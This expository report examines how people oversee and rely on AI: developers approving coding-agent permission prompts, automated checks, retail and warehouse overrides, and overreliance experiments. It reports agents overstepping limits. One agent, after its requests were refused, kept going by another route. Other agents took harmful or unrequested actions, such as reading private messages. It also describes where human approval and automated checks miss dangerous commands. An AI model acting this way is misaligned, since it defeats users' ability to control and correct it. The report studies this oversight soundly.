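In the mammogram experiment, when the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If that difference comes from years of reading scans unaided, radiologists trained with AI may be less able to catch its mistakes. Assigning each case to either the doctor or the AI would give radiologists some unaided practice, but mostly on uncertain cases. They would see few of the ordinary ones from which they learn what a healthy chest looks like.

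## Software developers approving an agent's actions

A software developer who works with a coding agent may have to approve or reject its actions dozens or hundreds of times a day. The agent writes code and does related tasks, such as running tests, installing software packages and deleting old files. Before many of these tasks, it shows a permission prompt with the command it proposes to run. If the developer approves, the command runs at once.

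Developers can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for running a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so the developer would have to open it to know what they were approving. The researchers examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some reports involved both).

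A developer who rejects an agent's commands may still not know whether the agent is complying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route respected the refusals.

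### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Anthropic suggests that many users scrutinize plans but approve commands by reflex.

A high approval rate alone does not show that developers are reviewing commands carelessly. If only 3% of commands deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Plans may also need correcting more often than commands, because misunderstandings of the task first become visible in the plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The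 second figure may be lower simply because such commands come up less often.

Developers are also better placed to judge plans than individual commands. In the coding sessions that Anthropic classified, users made most of the planning decisions but few of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. A developer who knows what they want can check a plan against it, but may have no opinion about which command should come next. Having an opinion seems to matter for plans too, since the data analysts mostly adopted whichever method their agent favoured.

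Users' settings are clearer evidence of inattention, because users can't read prompts that don't appear. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still see.

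### One dangerous command

Researchers can test whether people read permission prompts only if they know which prompts should be rejected. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

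Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the automated check could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, where their help was most needed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

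Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the command appeared after a set time, for example, people who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

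The testers were probably more tempted to approve the command than they would have been at work, because the code was not their own and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They may also have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the practitioners asked about permissions said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also had the advantages of knowing they were under evaluation and of seeing a clearly dangerous command, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look as harmless as setup.py.

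People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or reject each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The group blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

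Nearly a third of the approvals of unrequested actions were for a fairly harmless one, calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding calls to the airport, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions, which included posting publicly that the user was travelling and reading the user's private messages.

Yan's participants had an easier job than the testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and participants spent just over two minutes on the decisions. The testers had to find a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but together they suggest that people can review an agent's actions under some conditions.

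Anthropic also used a model to grade real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's share of harmful sessions would look lower.

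Anthropic published all these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers, so it stood to benefit if manual approval looked weak. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that constant prompts will not keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. The 13.6% figure would be more convincing if another group found a similar one among developers working on their own projects.

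### Why developers stop reading

Some developers say they don't read every permission request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

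Approving commands without reading them can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 100 prompts a day. Reading each one for ten seconds would take about 17 minutes a day, or nearly 28 hours for each dangerous command. That time is worthwhile if the command would erase a company's customer records but not if it would overwrite a temporary file, and the developer cannot know in advance which it will be.

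As with the fault detector that gives mostly false alarms, the people who design the prompts share responsibility for how developers respond. A prompt that appears before almost every command does not help a developer pick out the dangerous ones. Accuracy is also a misleading measure, because a developer in the example who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time but stops no dangerous commands.

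The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study might partly reflect learning from experience as well as fatigue. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Fatigue and learning both lead people to read less, which makes them more likely to miss a rare dangerous command.

Deadlines add to the problem. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the code the agent wrote. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learned from this developer's approvals might infer that they wanted to give the agent more freedom, when they were only in a hurry.

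Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could always allow the action, never allow it, or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, and people had approved nine in ten of those. In the group that saw every prompt, 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

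Setting rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

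### More automatic approval and more interruptions

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until the agent stops.

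Experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may be because people grow complacent and stop checking when nothing has gone wrong so far. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users change how they supervise the agent. New users approve each step, while experienced users let it work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

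Interviews support the idea that developers can oversee an agent in ways other than answering approval prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft. They found developers setting limits before the agent started, planning with it, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result afterwards. A developer who does all four could skip the approval prompts and still know a good deal about what the agent is doing.

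In real sessions, too, interruptions seem to be only a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they objected to its output, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Most of these corrections came after the agent had acted, too late to prevent any immediate damage.

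The increase in interruptions is limited evidence that developers are actively monitoring the agent. A developer who sees every approval prompt can stop the agent by rejecting a command, but one who has turned prompts off can only stop it by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people don't stop the agent more often overall.

Whether experienced users stop the agent more or less often than new users could depend on how many prompts each turn brings. As a rough calculation, suppose that each turn with manual approval brings three prompts and that users reject 3% of them. About 9% of those turns would then include a rejection. Experienced users go without prompts in about a fifth more of their sessions, so per 100 turns they would make about two fewer rejections but four more interruptions, and would stop the agent more often overall. With ten prompts per turn, they would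 make about five fewer rejections and the same four extra interruptions, so they would stop the agent slightly less often than new users.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's data, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

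Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have increased partly because people found a setting they had wanted from the start. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users all along, in which case the figures would partly describe who keeps using the agent rather than how users change.

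### Telling complacency from a change of method

The two readings lead to different predictions about serious mistakes by the agent. If experienced users have become complacent, they should stop fewer harmful actions than they did as beginners. If they have only changed how they supervise the agent, they should stop at least as many, though at a different point in the work.

Researchers could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the work of new and experienced users, with and without prompts, and counting how many each group stopped before the damage would have occurred. Following the same people over time would help separate the effect of experience from differences between those who stay and those who leave. It would help to know whether the people who turn off prompts also interrupt more, because the averages could combine one group that watches closely with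 another that has stopped looking.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures reviewers' effort as well as their approvals. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which another developer usually reviews before it is added. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

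Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely than a justified increase in trust, because they would expect reviewers who had learned to trust an agent to keep inspecting its code as thoroughly. That expectation is questionable, since better code gives reviewers less to comment on and it can be sensible to check a more reliable agent less closely. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same period, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but is consistent with both habituation and justified trust. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Counting the faults that emerged after approval would help settle the question.

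Even if experienced users watch an agent closely, watching cannot replace approval for every kind of action. A developer who sees an agent misunderstand a task can interrupt it after a few minutes and lose little, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can react. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 100 actions a day would still take about one irreversible action daily. The company argues that rules should not require people to approve every action. Its evidence supports that for routine steps, but gives less reason to drop approval for the rare irreversible ones.

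### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings of how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. About 70% of the variation came from neither source. The results seem to support the idea that each developer has a type, but the ratings came from a single questionnaire, and some people may just choose higher numbers than others.

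The survey also suggests that one type may not describe a developer's whole approach. Someone who reads every line of code before accepting it may still approve a file-deleting command without checking it. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

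Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not appear to compensate with other precautions either. They tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no clear link between the freedom they gave and their use of safeguards such as restricted access. We would expect such a link if experienced users were replacing approval with other controls. The survey relied on developers' own accounts at one point in time, so it cannot rule out that they were watching their agents more closely instead.

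## Shop, warehouse and bank staff with routine recommendations

The usual mistake in shops and warehouses is small, such as a merchant keeping a slow-selling part on the shelf or a packer using a bigger box than the computer chose. A developer who approves commands without reading them, by contrast, may go months without a loss before losing a whole database. Each shop or warehouse error may cost only a few cents or euros, but staff receive so many recommendations that the total can be large.

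Most of these decisions are operational, but setting clearance prices is tactical, because each price applies to many items across a whole country and limits the prices a manager can set later in the sale.

### How small errors add up

The figures in this example are invented. A retail chain's software makes 20,000 stock recommendations a week, and 95% of them are right. The chain's 400 shop managers reject 4% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. Each mistake costs €3, whether a manager rejects right advice or follows wrong advice.

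| | Recommendations a week | Overrides | Effect of the overrides on weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 19,000 | 760 | −€2,280 |
| Wrong advice | 1,000 | 300 | +€900 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,060 | −€1,380 |

Over a year, the overrides cost the chain about €72,000 compared with following every recommendation. But each manager makes only about two needless overrides a week, which together cost less than €6, so no manager would notice the loss from their own work.

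The result assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If following wrong advice were more than about two and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice, the same overrides would do more good than harm.

### Merchants who kept products in stock

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured what overrides cost a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from stores, but merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

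The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The experiment covered only products that the software had flagged, so this figure can't be applied to the whole company's profits.

Merchants' overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products. This is probably because growing products have short sales histories, which give the software little data for predicting demand. A merchant may know, for example, that a popular car is reaching the age at which it needs a certain part. This private information justifies an override, as it does when a judge knows something that a risk score leaves out.

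The researchers estimated that keeping a growing product gained about three times as much as keeping an older one lost. The merchants still lost money overall because growing products seem to have made up only about a tenth of the cases. Letting merchants override the software only for growing products would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the loss.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers improved on the software when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They made the forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. An override made under pressure may not reflect any knowledge of what customers will buy.

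Staff can also override the timing of a decision. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers put off orders that the software recommended and placed orders early, when it recommended none. A study that compared only the quantities ordered would miss some of these overrides.

### Packing instructions that are hard to follow

Workers in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box, and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

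The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm does not and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker cannot or does not want to carry out the instruction exactly. Suppose five items fit into a small box only if the worker turns one of them on its side and puts it in third. The instruction is correct, but a worker who tries it, fails and fetches a larger box loses time.

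Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make workers more obedient. They based the changes on what workers tended to do, not on each worker's cognitive style.

To test the new algorithm, the researchers randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. According to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), the trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. For the packages that the model targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. If such a package takes a minute to pack, the saving is 2.7 seconds, or 75 hours over 100,000 packages.

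The advice itself had changed, so the fall in overrides does not mean that workers trusted the algorithm more. Choosing a larger box in advance will also sometimes waste cardboard, because with the original algorithm workers kept about 70% of the targeted packages out of larger boxes. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that spending on boxes may rise but that fewer packing delays save more.

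Another Alibaba experiment gives some reason to doubt that dislike of algorithms caused the overrides. Researchers randomly assigned 50 warehouse workers to receive lists of items to collect either from a machine or from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm (Olin Business School, 2021). The machine group worked 17–19% more efficiently, and workers considered the machine's assignments fairer. The sample was small, and the experiment did not measure reliance directly because the lists were assignments rather than advice.

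### Clearance prices at Zara

Packers may override an instruction because it is awkward to carry out. Managers at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara often rejected the software's clearance prices, even though changing a price takes little effort. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) attributes much of this to an old habit.

Before Zara introduced the software, each country's manager received a weekly report on how long the stock would last at the current rate of sale. If the stock would outlast the clearance sale, the manager usually cut the price. The software instead forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue.

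The two methods can lead to different prices. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and could sell 80 at €60 or all 100 at €45. The lower price clears the stock but brings in €4,500, compared with €4,800 at the higher price.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara let managers override the software but expected them to follow it because their bonuses depended on revenue. In the winter sale of 2010, however, managers accepted only 61.0% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was almost 20%.

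Managers were more likely to override the software when the old rule called for a price cut. Each extra week the stock would last raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points.

A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups. With each extra price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The second result is statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own shops simplified the task by going back to the old rule, and franchise managers by leaving more of it to the software. If so, a franchise manager's apparent skepticism of the software might depend on how busy the week is.

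Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added the revenue the sale had earned so far, as a share of the stock's full-price value. This had no detectable effect. In 2012 it added the same figure for the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 points relative to that of the other managers. A manager may not know whether a figure of 40 is good, but seeing that last year's was 45 gives them a reason to reconsider.

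Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so something else may have contributed to the rise. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference may be chance, because people with an unusually high or low rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study cannot show how much of that came from following the software.

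### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

An experiment can show whether such overrides are costly. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm sets each price by default, and managers can override it with a larger discount. The algorithm can set a different price in each country, but a manager's discount applies in all of them.

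The researchers predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranked the managers' discounts by how the two compared. In the first experiment, they blocked a random selection of discounts from the lower-ranked half for 15 days. The managers who proposed the discounts did not know about the experiment. Blocking the discounts raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products earned little to begin with.

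In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products, the researchers blocked discounts regardless of their rank. Among products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the higher-ranked discounts reduced profit. Some of the managers' overrides were therefore valuable, and the ranking helped identify them in advance.

Both experiments lasted about two weeks. Blocking a discount may increase profit over that time but leave the company with clothes that it has to sell for less at the end of the season.

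### Investment advice at a savings bank

Bank staff often pass advice on to customers, who then decide whether to follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both steps at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside its training data. They asked 27 bankers to judge ten loans each, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend the investment and earned money for correct recommendations.

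The bankers' final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The true effect of involving the bankers could plausibly be anywhere from about eight points worse to about two points better.

The bankers disagreed with the AI's recommendation in about 81 of their 270 final decisions. Each loan either defaulted or did not, so either the banker or the AI was right in every disagreement. Judging by the figures, the bankers corrected the AI about 37 times and replaced a right recommendation with a wrong one about 44 times.

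In the second step, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. The researchers paid some of them according to how one of their investments turned out. They randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group received advice from the AI. The other two received the same advice as each other, from a banker working with the AI, but only one of them was told about the AI.

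For four of the loans, the AI gave the same advice as the bankers working with it. Customers' final decisions matched this advice 79.2% of the time when they believed it came from a banker and the AI, and 68.3% of the time when they believed it came from the AI alone. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05), and the quality of the advice cannot explain it because the advice was the same in both cases.

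Customers also did not seem to think that a banker and an AI together gave more accurate advice than a banker alone, since they followed the advice about as often when they thought the banker had worked alone. The banker's involvement had a stronger effect for riskier loans, and a follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust when a human was involved.

Yang and colleagues report that customers did better financially because they followed the advice more. Following it helped because seven of the ten recommendations were right. If customers followed right and wrong advice equally often, raising the rate at which they followed it from 68.3% to 79.2% would increase their share of good decisions from about 57% to 62%. If only three of the ten recommendations had been right, the same increase would have lowered the share from about 43% to 38%. A banker's involvement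 can therefore make bad advice more harmful, even if the banker doesn't make the advice itself any worse.

### Why underreliance is easier to see in routine work

Underreliance is easier to detect in shops and warehouses than in courts or boardrooms. Results arrive within days or weeks, companies measure them in money, and the software records what it recommended. Suppose software advises a shop to order 40 cartons of milk, but the manager orders 60 and sells 42. If each wasted carton costs €1 and each lost sale €0.50, the override wasted 18 cartons and cost €18, while following the advice would have lost two sales and cost €1. A court can't make this comparison for a defendant it detains, because it can't observe what the defendant would have done if released.

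Even in a shop, managers can't always compare the result of their decision with what would have happened otherwise. If the manager orders only 30 cartons of milk and sells them all, nobody knows how many more customers wanted some. A Zara manager who cuts a price sees what the shops sold at the lower price but not what they would have sold at the higher one. This may be why the managers kept their old habit despite seeing weekly sales figures. A company can estimate the missing result by comparing many similar products or shops, but an individual manager usually can't.

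Overreliance is harder to find in these records because when a manager follows wrong advice, the order matches the recommendation and looks normal. The car-parts and Zalando experiments tested the effect of preventing people from overriding software, so they measured the losses from overrides but not the losses from following bad advice. Underreliance may seem to be the main problem in routine work partly because companies can measure it more easily.

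Frequent overrides can make software hard to evaluate, as a dispute at Amazon shows. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), relaying a report by Business Insider, describes warehouse managers who ignored software that recommended how to assign staff, or asked engineers to turn it off. According to one internal document, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforced the recommendations. Another listed enforcing them as the goal for 2026. Amazon said that the report's central premise was wrong, that it was testing the software in a small number of US warehouses, and that managers still made the final decisions.

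Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports that some managers complained that the software recommended staffing cuts after brief dips in the number of packages and moved workers away from urgent areas. These managers may have had information the software lacked, or they may have been protecting their own teams, and the override rate alone cannot show which.

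Amazon could measure the effect of overrides by enforcing the recommendations on a random selection of shifts and comparing packages processed and labour costs with those on other shifts. The car-parts retailer learned what its merchants' overrides cost by following its software in only 15% of stores. If Amazon enforced the recommendations everywhere, it would have no current evidence of which overrides had been useful.

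## Experiments that sort users by behaviour

Several experiments have looked for distinct groups of users in people's choices and clicks, rather than in questionnaires like the ones executives filled in. Override records from shops and warehouses show how often staff depart from advice, but not whether staff fall into such groups or whether the same person would treat another system the same way.

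### A mixture of decision processes

Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, built a statistical model that searches recorded decisions for types. It assumes that people use a small number of decision processes, each with three steps:

1. The person judges the case alone, with some degree of confidence.
2. The AI gives a recommendation and states its confidence. The person averages this with their own estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right.
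3. The person compares the expected value of accepting and rejecting the recommendation, counting a penalty for a wrong answer. They usually choose the better option, but not always.

The types differ mainly in two numbers from the third step. The perceived penalty is how bad a wrong answer seems to the person, and sensitivity is how reliably they choose the option that looks better to them.

Lu and colleagues fitted the model by alternately estimating how likely each process was to have produced each decision and adjusting the processes to fit the decisions better. They repeated this with two to six processes and kept the number that best balanced fit against complexity. To predict a new decision, the model finds similar decisions in the data, gives each process a weight close to the one it had for those decisions, and blends the processes' predictions.

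They applied it to data from three earlier studies in which laypeople judged loans, diabetes cases or strangers' incomes with an AI's help:

| Task | Type | Perceived penalty | Sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 0.81 | 2.41 | 26% |
| Diabetes | II | 0.92 | 4.72 | 74% |
| Loans | I | 0.44 | 3.24 | 29% |
| Loans | II | 0.52 | 4.73 | 38% |
| Loans | III | 0.66 | 7.25 | 33% |
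| Income | I | 0.61 | 1.83 | 13% |
| Income | II | 0.93 | 4.40 | 87% |

The two types differ in how selectively they accept recommendations, so they are not delegators and skeptics. In a simple version of the third step, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one subtracts the perceived penalty. If a person in the diabetes task thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being right and the AI states 90%, the average is 60%. Type I would then accept the recommendation about 71% of the time and Type II about 86%. If the average were 40%, Type I would accept 29% of the time and Type II 14%. Lu and colleagues describe Type I as more trusting because it accepts more recommendations that seem doubtful. In this version, it also rejects more that seem sound, so "less selective" is a better description.

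The evidence that there are several types of user is modest. Lu and colleagues fitted their mixture model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted 77.0% of the diabetes decisions correctly, compared with 75.4% for the best rival model. A rival did slightly better on loans (64.6% against 63.2%) and on income (82.6% against 80.5%), though the mixture model assigned better probabilities to the decisions in all three tasks. The search for the best number of types also started at two, so it could not have shown that one was enough.

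The model assigns its weights to decisions rather than people, so the same person can look like Type I on one case and Type II on the next. The shares in the table therefore describe decisions more than people. The researchers also split the data at random rather than by date, so their test shows that the model can predict unseen choices, but not that someone who resembles one type this month will resemble it next month.

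### Signs of overreliance in clicks and scrolling

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did while they worked with a chatbot, because a final choice reveals little about how a person reached it. The participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them if challenged. They measured overreliance by how far these errors affected the finished work.

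A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and checked which groups came from people with high or low overreliance. They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people with high overreliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once, and did not edit it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
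- In the summary and trip tasks, people with low overreliance began by reading the task page.
- In the ranking task, people with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds, checking the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low overreliance read its answer first, then ranked the items on their own.
- When summarising the article, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly to prominent places and moved large blocks of text. Those with low overreliance made small corrections to particular words and sentences.
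- In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance paused, asked the chatbot a sceptical question, and then accepted its answer.

Only nine people showed the last pattern, but it resembles what happened to the consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work. One participant reported discussing their disagreement with the chatbot and said "it convinced me", so a record of challenges to an AI is a poor measure of independent judgment.

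The patterns may indicate heavy reliance in general rather than overreliance. The chatbot's answers always contained errors, so people who copied more of them also copied more errors. If the answers had been right, pasting them would have been efficient. Each task had a 15-minute limit, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks. Of the 54 groups of actions that passed the researchers' reliability checks, 36 had no significant link to high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues suggest software could use the patterns to intervene at the right moment, but say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

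### Giving up "I don't know"

A person given AI advice can follow it, reject it or decline to answer, which in many jobs means passing the case to someone better informed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects the choice to decline.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say that they did not know. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used was almost always wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could ask for its answer. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents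 for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying they did not know.

| Share of questions that participants declined to answer | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

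When participants were not paid for accuracy, those with AI got 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The AI users must have got some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, participants paid for accuracy consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the payment, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less than people without AI. The payments may have been too small, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

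People seem to have erred more in what they believed about the AI than in deciding to answer. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering looked worthwhile to them. But they got only 17% right and declined to answer 2%, losing an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

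Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and many will have found AI reliable on other subjects. The experiments do not show what happens when the advice is mostly right, in which case it would be reasonable to say "I don't know" less often.

The effect was so large that few participants could have been a cautious type. If participants declined 2% of six questions on average, at most 12% of them could have declined even once. Many people who would have admitted ignorance without AI no longer did so when it offered them an answer.

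### Following faulty answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their participants worked on seven puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

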